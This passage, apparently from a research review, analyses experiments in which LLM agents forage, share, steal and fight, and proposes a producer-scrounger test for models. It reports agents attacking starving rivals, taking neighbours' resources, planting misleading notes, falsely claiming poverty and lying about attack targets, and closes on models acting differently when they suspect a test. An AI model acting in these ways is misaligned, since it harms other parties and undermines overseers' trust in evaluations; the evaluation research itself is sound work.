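The program recorded every transfer of energy, but most findings about behaviour depend on tags that Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned after reading each agent's log. Four of the tags are close to categories ecologists use.

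| Tag | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Foraging | Repeatedly searches for food and eats it |
| Predation | Keeps hunting one particular agent |
| Altruism | Repeatedly gives away resources with no clear benefit to itself |
| Reciprocity | Keeps exchanging favours with the same agents |

There is no tag for scrounging. An agent that followed others to the food they had found would probably count as a forager.

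The tags also don't reliably measure how often something happened. Claude had instructions to merge similar events into one entry, so an agent that stole thirty times could receive the same single tag as one that stole three times. The highest figure for aggression, 0.12 tags per agent, means about one tag for every eight agents and doesn't measure the number of attacks. Altruism is also hard to distinguish from reciprocity. One agent gave away 5 units of energy and noted that it wanted to build trust, so it may have expected something in return.

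In a second pass, Claude checked its tags against the log and could reject or correct them. It was instructed to verify the existing tags rather than start again, so anything it had missed the first time was likely to stay missing. *TerraLingua* mentions a comparison with human assessments but gives no figures for how well the two agreed.

Other studies give reason for caution about using models to label agent logs. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model labelled the same 56 steps from agent logs. Their agreement on four types of behaviour ranged from 0.11 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model marked reasoning in 18 steps and the person in only 8. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) had three newer models label logs independently, and all three gave the same detailed label to 330 of 523 matched passages, or 63 percent. They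 agreed more often on broad categories.

Emergence World's researchers could check accusations of lying against the town's records. The classifier flagged 28 statements in the mixed town as deceptive. The records confirmed 12 of those flags and contradicted 7, and the other 9 could not be checked. Some of the wrongly flagged statements were truthful reports of a theft.

The finding about unreadable notes is the more secure of the two results on aggression in *TerraLingua* because the program's own count of energy taken supports it. The finding about abundant food relies mainly on the tags.

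### What the extra time adds

Long runs let agents respond to free-riding and theft in ways that a short game rules out. On its first day, the Claude town passed a tax to counter free-riding, which took credits from inactive agents and redistributed them. The idea came partly from the resource strategist's instructions, which called for taxes and an economy that punished inaction. In *TerraLingua*, one agent left a note warning that there was little food to the south, and recorded privately that it hoped to keep the area for itself. Misleading rivals in this way increases the finder's share, which the basic producer-scrounger game treats as fixed.

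Long runs also reveal delayed reactions. The Claude agents in the mixed town broke no rules in the first nine days, so a nine-day run would have missed their later violations. But the longer a run lasts, the harder it is to separate the effects of the model, its role, its memories and its neighbours' behaviour. Emergence World compared models without varying how scarce credits were, and *TerraLingua* varied the food supply but used only one model, so neither can show whether two models respond differently to scarcity.

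Alisch and colleagues separated some of these influences by saving agents partway through a run and swapping their accumulated memories, leaving the model and the assigned character unchanged. The agent that received the memories moved about 60 percent of the way towards the donor's behaviour, slightly further than when the researchers swapped the characters instead. The same method could test whether Kade had learned bad norms or was only retaliating. A researcher could give Kade's memories to a Claude agent in a peaceful town and see whether it stole from neighbours that had never harmed it.

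## Whether differences between models are stable or come from the prompt

In the starvation trials, GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when one added sentence presented the situation as a game. It makes sense to check how often chance alone would produce such a drop before asking how the sentence affected the model.

### What six trials can show

The percentages from those trials are all multiples of one sixth, which, together with the published standard deviations, suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials under the default prompt and one of six under the game prompt.

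If the added sentence made no difference, the six attacks were equally likely to fall in any six of the twelve trials. There are 924 ways to pick six trials from twelve. In 36 of them, five attacks fall in the default trials and one in the game trials, and in one more, all six fall in the default trials. Including the equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles the total from 37 to 74, and 74/924 is about 0.08. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the result is below 0.05.

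GPT-4o's default attack rate is also very uncertain. The model attacked in five of six trials, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 36 to 99.6 percent.

The sentence may still have had an effect. Even if the true rates were five in six and one in six, an experiment this small would reach significance at the 0.05 level only 38 percent of the time. With twelve trials per condition, the same percentages would give a p-value of 0.003.

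The results from the other models add a little evidence. Only GPT-4o and the two Gemini models ever attacked, and together they did so in 11 of 18 default trials and 4 of 18 game trials. An exact test that compares each model only with itself gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the sentence probably did reduce attacks.

The differences between models under the default prompt are harder to attribute to chance. There were attacks in 11 of the eight models' 48 trials, but five of the models never attacked. If all eight had the same attack rate, the 11 attacks would be spread this unevenly only about once in 2,500 experiments. Under the game prompt, though, GPT-4o attacked only once, which is no longer enough to distinguish it from those five.

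### The same game in other words

Reading a model's probabilities directly deals with luck more cleanly than counting its choices. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used this method with seven models. In one of its two games, four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Purely selfish players would take about 18 each, but the group does best when each player takes about 11.5.

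Some prompts included a pre-filled default choice, followed by one of four sentences about it. The neutral version described the value as pre-selected and changeable. The explicit version told the model it could keep the value or choose another, the permissive version invited it to select whatever number it preferred, and the fourth presented the value as the system's suggestion. The rules and payoffs stayed the same.

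The table shows the probability, in percent, that a model would take 26 tokens when 26 was the default. There is no good strategic reason to take that many. GPT-5.4 mini is missing because two of its four figures were unavailable.

| Model | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | System suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 88 | 50 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33 | 86 | 71 | 100 |
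| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 | 99 | 49 | 100 |

Qwen went from 0 to 90 percent because of one sentence. Llama also responded to the wording, although it looks immune. When the default was 18, it chose 18 with a probability of at least 99 percent under three of the wordings and 0 percent under the permissive one.

Across all the defaults in this game, pre-filling a number raised the probability of choosing it by an average of 70 percentage points under the explicit wording and 42 under the permissive one. In the second game, where players contribute to a common project that needs 60 tokens, the increases were 43 and 15 points. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording of a default matters more than which model reads it. However, GPT-5.1 followed the default of 26 under every wording (first row of the table), which gives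 some reason to doubt this conclusion.

The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the method excluded Claude and Gemini because it needs access to a model's probabilities. Defaults also influenced the models less when they had three options instead of 31. A forager that only chooses between searching and watching may therefore be less susceptible to defaults, although a message that repeats its last action could act as one.

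Translating a prompt changes its wording more drastically. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of a model each decided whether to pay 10 into the common fund. Some copies had instructions to be cooperative and others to be selfish.

With the cooperative instruction, the models contributed more often in English. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, at 29 percentage points, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. With the selfish instruction, no model contributed more than about 2 percent of the time in either language. Whether the models were told to be cooperative or selfish therefore mattered far more than the language. Each average came from only six to ten runs.

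Huynh and colleagues also make the broader claim that language affects strategy more strongly than the model does. They base this on a second analysis, in which a trained classifier labelled each player's moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as one of four textbook strategies. According to the main text, Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, but according to the appendix, English prompts did. In the abstract, they claim only that the effect of language is "at times" as strong as that of the model.

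A language gap can also come from misunderstanding. When the researchers divided all the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the small numbers in Vietnamese and made its penalties larger instead of smaller. A tester who saw only the model's choices might have attributed them to spite.

### When the prompt changes the stakes

Survival prompts usually change both the wording and the rules of the game. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its agents chose internet memes to post about news events and earned points when a post did well. Some memes were harmful, such as ones that mocked a disability or spread a fabricated claim. A moderator removed 30 percent of the harmful posts and deducted points for them.

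In the survival condition, an agent had to reach a higher points target or leave the simulation. The prompt also included a history of losses and described them as the agent's fault. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this condition, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.4 to 19.3).

The researchers then varied the parts of the prompt separately with three of the models.

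| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demand as many points as possible | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Raise the target only | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Add elimination, in calm language | 9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Add aggressive language to elimination | 2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect. The rule goes beyond prompt framing because it gives an agent a new reason to take risks, much as a bird far short of food at dusk may gamble on a large find. The harmful memes were a poor gamble on average, since the best one for an event earned about half as much as the best funny one, but the agents did not know the exact payoffs.

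Sakib and colleagues also had the same three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves. Harmful choices rose by 9.1 points, even though the model's own place was no longer at stake. A drive to survive should have made them rarer, so this result is another reason to doubt that attacks in the starvation trials came from a survival instinct.

Giving agents permission in a prompt can change their behaviour even when it doesn't affect the payoffs. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of GPT-5-mini in a world where they built industry and armies, attacked neighbours and wore down a shared environment. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack next. These announcements were false 44 percent of the time by default and 65 percent when the prompt explicitly allowed lying, although agents were able to lie in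 both cases.

Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17 to 34 percent of announcements. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 percent of announcements, with or without permission.

The word "lying" may be too strong for some of these cases. Agents made their announcements a turn before they acted and saw their neighbours' latest strength in between, so an honest change of plan would count as a lie. The roughly 18,700 announcements are also not independent, because they came from a much smaller number of runs in which agents reacted to one another. Every agent ran on GPT-5-mini, so the experiment cannot show whether permission would affect other models in the same way.

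### Profiles that carry over

Kumar and colleagues could predict the quality of team reports from how 41 models played their six games, which suggests that the prompt does not fully explain a model's behaviour. If it did, behaviour in one game would be no guide to what the model does elsewhere. The evidence comes from 17,388 simulations of teams on a shared budget, covering 3,473 combinations of model and condition.

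The most consistent predictor was a game in which players draw on a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that drew more than average later wrote worse reports by all three measures. Drawing one standard deviation more was associated with a drop of 0.23 in completeness and 0.16 in quality, on scales from 0 to 1, but only 0.02 in accuracy. These estimates control for model size and for scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Changing the prompt template for the games made no detectable difference, which is direct evidence that the profiles do not depend on one wording.

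Other results are harder to interpret as a general willingness to cooperate. Models that took more from the common pool of 100 tokens wrote reports that were less accurate but of higher quality. When players could punish one another, taking more was instead associated with lower quality. The two games are so similar that the statistical model probably could not separate their effects well.

The published intervals are also probably too narrow. Each model has the same game scores in every condition, so there are only 41 independent score profiles. The main equation has no term for other lasting differences between models, so it treats the 3,473 conditions almost as if each came from a different model.

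The game mattered much more than the model family. Models came close to the best outcome for the group in 64 percent of cases in one coordination game, but in 0.5 percent in the common-pool game. Reasoning models were no less cooperative on average than other models, whereas in the public goods game o1-mini kept most of its tokens.

A model's behaviour can also change with the prompt and still be predictable. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The same instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. After seeing a model in only five to ten scenarios, the paper's method could still predict its behaviour in new ones, explaining about half of the variation on average (R² = 0.51) and more in the best case (R² = 0.70).

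So a model may have a consistent way of responding to situations even if its rate of cooperation varies. For example, Za and colleagues report that models that seemed to favour copies of themselves cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own. A tester who moved such a model from a uniform group to a mixed one might see it cooperate less and conclude that its way of responding had changed, when it was applying the same rule to different partners.

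*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the round-by-round prompt by asking three models to write a strategy in words and then turn it into code, which played the game without further help from the model. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies with instructions to be group-minded and 512 with instructions to be selfish. The instructions used four synonyms for each attitude.

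The table shows what percentage of the time the strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible history of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. The group-minded figure comes first.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 / 8 | 79 / 19 | 51 / 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39 / 14 | 70 / 22 | 33 / 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67 / 9 | 91 / 24 | 67 / 15 |

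In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute to preventing a disaster. Gemini's group-minded strategies were the least cooperative in all three games. Each figure is based on hundreds of strategies, so chance is unlikely to explain this. For each attitude, nearly all the synonyms also produced similar behaviour.

The ranking is less stable for selfish strategies. Gemini's were the most cooperative in the public goods game but the least cooperative with the shared stock. When all the strategies in a group came from one model, even selfish Gemini groups did well in the public goods game, while selfish GPT groups earned almost the lowest possible total. But in groups of 64 sharing a stock, Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare, even when all of them were group-minded. Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256, and none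 of the three models did best in every game and group size.

Most of these experiments include only a few models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for usually testing only three to seven models, often from one or two companies. With so few companies, a trait of one company's training can look like a trait of one model. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) describes that paper's benchmark as covering 25 models and 38 games, with a 48-fold range in cooperation. Such a ratio depends heavily on the lowest score. For example, scores of 1 percent and 48 percent would produce a 48-fold range.

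Teo instead tested a single model family, Qwen 2.5, under 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, training stage and framing. In a public goods game, models with only basic training made smaller opening contributions than those also trained to follow instructions. Storing the model's numbers with 4 or 8 bits made no detectable difference. The models cooperated more when the prompt gave the game no fixed end, but they did not defect in a round the prompt labelled as the last. They seem to have reacted to the general kind of game without working out what the final round implied.

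### One company's models in several experiments

Anthropic's Claude models appear in three of the foraging experiments, which allows a rough check on whether a company's models keep the same rank from one test to the next.

| Experiment | Claude model | Result | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two starving agents | Sonnet 4, 3.5 Haiku | No attacks | Tied for fewest with three of eight models |
| Corn in a neighbour's field | Sonnet 5 | Took 1.9 of 5 loads | Tied for least of nine |
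| Corn in a neighbour's field | Haiku 4.5 | Took 4.1 of 5 loads | Third most of nine |
| Simulated town | Sonnet 4.6 | No crimes | Fewest of four |
| Simulated town | Sonnet 4.6 | 18 false claims of having no credits | Most of four |

The Claude models used no force in any of these experiments. The ranking does not hold for exploiting others without force, where Haiku 4.5 took most of the neighbour's corn and Sonnet 4.6 made the most false claims of poverty. Attack rates alone would not have predicted either result. The table also covers five versions of Claude, so it cannot show whether any one of them behaves consistently.

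Under the same name, GPT-4o-mini looked generous in some experiments and ruthless in others. It never attacked in the starvation trials, and it gave away about three quarters of its tokens in the public goods game, more than all but one of the other models. But it also took more of the neighbour's corn than any other model and drove over nearly every animal in its way.

Models from one company can differ as much as models from different companies. In the meme experiment by Sakib and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose harmful memes 26.1 percent of the time without survival pressure, while its Gemma 3 12B did so 78.8 percent of the time. A single score for Google's models would misrepresent both, though posting a harmful meme is not the same as scrounging.

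### Splitting up the variation

An experiment can compare how much the model and the prompt each affect behavior if every model plays under every wording several times. Suppose three models each play the seed game in groups of ten identical copies. One prompt calls the second option "scrounge" and the other calls it "join". The table shows the percentage of choices that were searches in each of two runs.

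| Model | "Scrounge" | "Join" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65, 75 | 65, 75 | 70 |
| B | 65, 75 | 25, 35 | 50 |
| C | 35, 45 | 15, 25 | 30 |

Each run counts as one observation because the ten copies in it react to one another. The twelve figures average 50, and their squared distances from 50 add up to 5,500. This total splits exactly into four parts.

- **Model.** The models' averages lie 20, 0 and 20 points from 50. Each covers four runs, so this part is 4 × (400 + 0 + 400) = 3,200.
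- **Wording.** The average is 60 with "scrounge" and 40 with "join". Each covers six runs, which gives 6 × (100 + 100) = 1,200.
- **Model-by-wording.** If "scrounge" added 10 points for every model, A would average 80 under it, but A averages 70. Four of the six combinations are 10 points off in this way, with two runs each, which gives 2 × 4 × 100 = 800.
- **Run.** Every run lies 5 points from the average for its combination, so this part is 12 × 25 = 300.

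The model accounts for 58 percent of the variation, prompt wording for 22 percent, the combination of the two for 15 percent and differences between runs for 5 percent. Chance inflates the model's share because there are so few models and wordings. Correcting for this in the same way as for repeatability lowers it to 46 percent.

A tester who used only the "scrounge" prompt would have attributed 89 percent to the model and concluded that A and B were alike. A tester who used only the "join" prompt would have attributed 95 percent to the model, and A would have seemed more than twice as likely to search as B. Both would have found large, repeatable differences between models but disagreed about what those differences were.

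The table below breaks down the published figures from three of the experiments, without the correction for chance. The last column includes any differences between runs and, for the written strategies, differences between games.

| Behaviour | Model | Wording or instruction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a default of 26 | 63% | 16% | 20% |
| Following a default of 18 | 6% | 64% | 29% |
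| Choosing harmful memes, ten models | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| Choosing harmful memes, without Gemma | 34% | 56% | 9% |
| Cooperating in written strategies | 5% | 75% | 20% |

The first two rows come from the same experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. Each row covers the six models with complete figures for that number, and five of those models appear in both rows. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model, which is true for 18 but not for 26.

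How different models appear can depend heavily on which ones a researcher includes, as the harmful memes show. Both Gemma models chose harmful memes in over 70 percent of cases even without survival pressure, far more than any other model. Leaving out both Gemmas cuts the model's share from 81 to 34 percent.

In the study in the last row, Willis and colleagues told the models outright to be selfish or group-minded, and an instruction that strong leaves little room for anything else to affect behavior. The result therefore does not show that models are nearly interchangeable. If the prompts were two neutral descriptions of the same game, the choice of model would probably account for more of the variation in behavior.

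### What would count as a disposition

Repeating a test is not enough to show that a difference between models is independent of the prompt. In Brazilek and colleagues' farming game, the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lasted for six weeks, but it almost disappeared when the prompt left out four lines of driving advice.

Lasting differences between the great tits accounted for about half of the variation in their choices, which is a reasonable standard for language models. To match it, differences between models should account for about half of the variation in their choices, after correcting for chance, across many wordings chosen before the tester sees any results. The models' ranking under half of those wordings should also predict their ranking under the other half. With only a handful of models, the estimate of how much variation they account for would be too uncertain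 to mean much.

Varying the wording of one game would show only whether a model behaves consistently in that game. A claim that the model tends to live off others also needs evidence from games with different payoffs, such as one where it can share a find and one where it can take food by force. The Claude models' results suggest that a model's behavior in one of these games may not predict its behavior in the other.

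The choice of model can also explain a large share of the variation in results because some models are more skilled than others, and that difference would persist under almost any rewording of the prompt. The tester therefore still has to check that the models can state the payoffs correctly.

If much of the variation comes from the combination of model and wording, the models react differently to the same text. Such a reaction is worth knowing about if it recurs in new runs, and the predictions by Za and colleagues suggest that some do. But it would support only a narrow claim, such as that model B searches less when the alternative is called "joining".

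Like repeatability, the model share does not reflect a tendency that all the models have in common. If every model searched 20 points more than the equilibrium predicts, the excess would appear only in the overall average.

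## How a producer-scrounger test for language models could be built

The producer-scrounger formula could reveal even a tendency that all models share, because its predictions don't depend on the models. A test based on it is still a proposal, but the earlier experiments show fairly clearly what it would need.

### The basic game

Twenty copies of one model play for 30 rounds. Before each round, the program divides them at random into two groups of ten or four groups of five. Each agent privately chooses either to search or to watch. Every searcher finds one patch of 20 seeds. It eats the first 2, 6 or 10 seeds, which makes the finder's share 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, then splits the rest equally with all the watchers in its group. The program shows each agent how many of its group searched and how much the agent itself ate, but not who did what.

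These rules remove several other reasons for searching or watching. New patches appear every round, so an agent that stops searching can't be doing so to conserve food. Agents don't starve, so they have no need to gamble to survive. Reshuffling the groups makes it hard for agents to use threats to keep one another searching. If all ten search, each eats 20 seeds whatever the finder's share is, so changing the share changes only the temptation to watch.

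The prompt also has to state a goal, such as eating as many seeds as possible over the 30 rounds, because predictions based on payoffs apply only to an agent that has a reason to want those payoffs.

The table gives the predicted proportion of searchers by the standard formula and by the two other benchmarks for small groups.

| Group size | Finder's share | Equal-payoff mix | Stable split | Everyone randomises alike |
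|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 or 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 |

Groups of five are a poor test when the finder's share is 0.5. A lone watcher among four searchers eats 20 seeds, the same number it would get by searching, so a group in which every agent always searches is also in equilibrium. The main analysis should therefore use groups of ten. Groups of five are still useful for checking whether agents search more in smaller groups, as the formula predicts.

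### The slope and the height of the line

The main measure is the slope of the line when the proportion of searchers is plotted against the finder's share. In the formula, the proportion equals the finder's share plus a constant, so the slope is one. With these three settings, the best-fitting slope is the proportion at 0.5 minus the proportion at 0.1, divided by 0.4. The middle setting shows whether the line is straight.

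Four groups of ten might produce these percentages of searchers.

| Group | Share 0.1 | Share 0.3 | Share 0.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the formula | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shifted | 50 | 70 | 90 | 1 |
| Steep | 0 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |

The flat group ignores the environment. The shifted group responds to the environment but leans towards searching. If that lean persists after rewording and with new partners, it may be a disposition. A line shifted downwards would mean a lean towards joining others' finds. The steep group overreacts to the finder's share, as agents might if they considered only how much food they would get before others arrived.

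The height of the line is harder to interpret than its slope. The stable split is 0.1 above the equal-payoff mix in every row of the first table, so a group that searches ten percentage points more than the formula predicts may consist of selfish agents that have adjusted well. The slope is one for both the stable split and the equal-payoff mix. It is also close to one if ten agents all randomise with the same probabilities, but about 1.5 if five agents do.

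The program should score the last ten rounds, because Mottley and Giraldeau's finches took days to settle. It should report the first round separately, since that is the only round the agents play before getting any feedback.

A group can also reach the right average for the wrong reasons. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents the same foraging task that 764 people had done. Each player chose one of nine locations, and more distant locations had both higher rewards and a higher risk of a predator. Players foraged alone for 120 trials, then in pairs for 60, with each pair foraging at the midpoint of its two choices.

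People and agents both moved towards their partners on average. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner, and this response was about five times weaker in the agents. Only people showed a detectable response to their partner's last move. A foraging game could include a similar check by testing whether agents switch tactics after rounds in which the other tactic would have yielded more. Asking them why they switched is a poor substitute. When Okada and colleagues had agents divide the credit or blame for each outcome, the answers bore little relation to how far the agents compromised, and 74 percent were an even split.

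### One agent among scripted foragers

Foster's results suggest that ten copies of a model may all make the same choice in the first round. A tester can avoid this by scripting nine of the ten foragers and telling the remaining agent how many of the nine will search.

The selfish choice then depends on how many others search. At a finder's share of 0.3, if three others search, the agent gets 8 seeds by searching and 5.25 by watching, so it should search. If six others search, it gets 9.5 by searching and 16.8 by watching, so it should watch. At this share, a selfish agent searches when at most four others do. The cut-off is two others at a share of 0.1 and six at a share of 0.5.

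Each model therefore has a measurable switching point at each finder's share. A model that keeps searching when six others are already searching gives up 7.3 seeds, and the others gain a total of 27.3. If it understands the payoffs, it is acting as though a seed for someone else were worth at least 0.27 of a seed for itself. A model that watches when nobody else is searching gets nothing, so selfishness can't explain that choice, which is probably a misunderstanding or a habit.

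Avila-Chauvet and colleagues used the same arrangement with students. That arrangement cannot show whether a group of agents would reach the equilibrium on its own, so the group game is still necessary.

### Adding force

In a second version of the game, the finder can defend its leftovers, which it can't do in the basic game. The program pairs a finder that has eaten 6 of its 20 seeds with one challenger, which can leave with nothing or attack for the remaining 14. The finder can resist or give way. Each side loses the equivalent of 4 seeds in a fight, and the prompt includes the challenger's chance of winning.

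| Challenger's chance of winning | Attacking a finder that resists earns | Resisting earns | Selfish prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2 | 7.2 | No attack |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | An attack and a fight |
| 80% | 7.2 | −1.2 | An attack, and the finder gives way |

The finder gains nothing more by giving way, so it should resist only when the expected gain from doing so is positive. A model that never attacks would match only the first row, while one that always defends its food would match the first two rows but miss the third, where tolerating theft is the better choice.

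The amount a finder has already eaten should also affect whether it fights. If the challenger wins 65 percent of fights, a finder should defend 14 seeds, because it can expect to keep 4.9 and fighting uses up the equivalent of 4. If it has already eaten 10 seeds and only 10 remain, it can expect to keep just 3.5 and should give way.

The simulated worlds almost never recorded what victims would have chosen. The program can fix this by asking every finder in advance what it will do if challenged, so even a run with no attacks provides data on defence. It should also count every chance to attack. Researchers should test these choices separately before combining them with the choice between searching and watching, because the threat of a fight also changes how many agents should search.

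### Wordings, company and missing answers

Every setting needs at least three wordings with the same payoffs. The neutral wording refers to tokens and options A and B. The animal wording describes birds looking for patches of seeds. In the office wording, salespeople either look for new clients or wait for colleagues' leads, and whoever finds a client books the first few orders before the others hear of it. None should use words such as "scrounge", "steal" or "team". Half of the prompts should list searching first and half watching first, and results for the two halves should be reported separately.

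Comprehension questions would show whether a flat line comes from not understanding the payoffs. The program could describe a group in which three other agents are searching, then ask what each choice would earn. It should put these questions to separate copies of the model, because working through the answers might coach the agents about to play. If those copies can calculate the payoffs but the players still ignore them, the problem lies in applying that knowledge to the choice.

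Testing each model among its own copies is common. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) ran every player in a tournament on the same model to isolate that model's tendencies. But comparing models this way changes both the player and its groupmates. A mixed group separates the two effects only if the tester recalculates the prediction for the new groupmates. Suppose five selfish agents share a group of ten with five agents from another model that always search. At a finder's share of 0.3, all five selfish agents should watch, whereas about half of them would have searched among their own copies. Their search rate would fall to zero with no change in disposition, and a tester who didn't recalculate the prediction might wrongly conclude that the other model's generosity had corrupted them.

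The program also has to count invalid replies separately. Suppose a model fails to choose in 19 percent of rounds, as Qwen3-14B did in Jha and colleagues' experiment, and searches in half of the rest. If the program recorded the failures as watching, the model would appear to search only 40.5 percent of the time. An agent that gives no valid answer after one retry should sit out the round, and the program should calculate the payoffs for the smaller group.

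### How many runs it would take

The test should be able to detect a difference of ten percentage points, because that is the predicted effect of group size and also the gap between the first two benchmarks. Suppose a tester wants to tell a true search rate of 30 percent from one of 40 percent, with 80 percent power, meaning that a real difference of this size would be detected four times in five. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

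[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356.

Decisions by agents that play together are not independent, so the test needs a larger sample. If the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.2 and each run has ten agents, the tester has to multiply the sample size needed for independent decisions by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. This brings the total to about 1,000 decisions per arm, or 100 runs. More rounds with the same agents reduce noise but don't count as new runs.

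Adding agents to each run helps little. With 20 agents per run, as in the reshuffled game, the multiplier is 4.8, and the tester needs about 1,700 decisions from 86 runs. The tester would need at least 72 runs however many agents each had.

The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the real value in this game could be very different. If all the copies in a run always made the same choice, the correlation would be 1 and each arm would need 356 runs. If exactly four agents in ten searched in every run, the runs would hardly vary and each arm would need only a few. About twenty pilot runs would give a rough estimate of the correlation before the tester paid for the rest.

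Three finder's shares, two group sizes and three wordings make 18 combinations. Fifteen runs per combination would put 90 at each finder's share and 90 under each wording. Because every run counts towards several comparisons, no combination needs 86 runs of its own. The total is 270 runs and 162,000 replies per model, which is a lot for one model, given that Za and colleagues analysed 200,000 decisions across seven. With the assumed correlation, the 95 percent interval for the overall slope would extend about 0.16 either side of the estimate, or 0.28 within a single wording. A tester who only wanted to tell a slope of one from a flat line would need fewer than ten runs at each end of the range.

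The scripted version costs less to run. Its agents never meet, so they can't influence one another, and 356 decisions can come from 356 short conversations. This works only if the prompts vary, because 356 identical answers to the same prompt amount to roughly one observation.

### Textbook answers and hidden rules

The producer-scrounger game has been in the scientific literature since 1981, so a model may recognise it and recall the formula. This is less of a problem than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is a specific action, defection. An agent that knows 40 percent of the group should search still doesn't know whether it should be one of them. But a model that recognised the game could still adjust its choices to the finder's share without responding to anything that had happened during play.

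Gupta, Zhong and colleagues argue in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS 2026) that when a prompt ties each action directly to a reward, a model may retrieve a strategy from its training instead of reasoning about the situation. To try to avoid this, they never state the payoff rule in the prompts for their fishing game.

Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish left, and the remaining fish then breed. The agent eats a fixed amount each round and starves if its savings fall below zero. It can spend some of its savings to punish another agent, see how well a few others have done, and propose and vote on a shared rule. It has to learn from the results how all of this affects its savings.

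Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. Some societies started with altruistic beliefs, some with selfish ones and some with a mixture. When fish bred quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in how long a society lasted, and the starting beliefs for only 2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. When fish bred slowly, the choice of model accounted for only 6 percent of the variation, and only one pair of models differed clearly. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved even when fish bred quickly, because they caught too little.

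Withholding the rule doesn't remove every cue. One of the starting beliefs was "Preserve the lake for future generations", which would remind many readers, and probably many models, of the tragedy of the commons. Withholding the rule also makes the game harder, so a model that fails may be bad at inferring the rule rather than bad at sharing.

A foraging test could use both versions. In the hidden version, the prompt would describe the two options without saying how many seeds the finder eats first, and agents would learn from their meals, as birds do. A slope near one in both versions would suggest that the agents respond to what they earn, while a slope near one only when the prompt states the rule would suggest that they are working from the description.

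### Models that suspect a test

An agent that thinks a researcher is grading its kindness may search more than it otherwise would, making it look more generous than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts as cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The company gave little indication of how the choices changed. Reading a model's stated reasoning may not reveal this effect, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

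A model's beliefs about what a test measures may affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to behave well for evaluators would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Naming the wrong purpose shifted its performance in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

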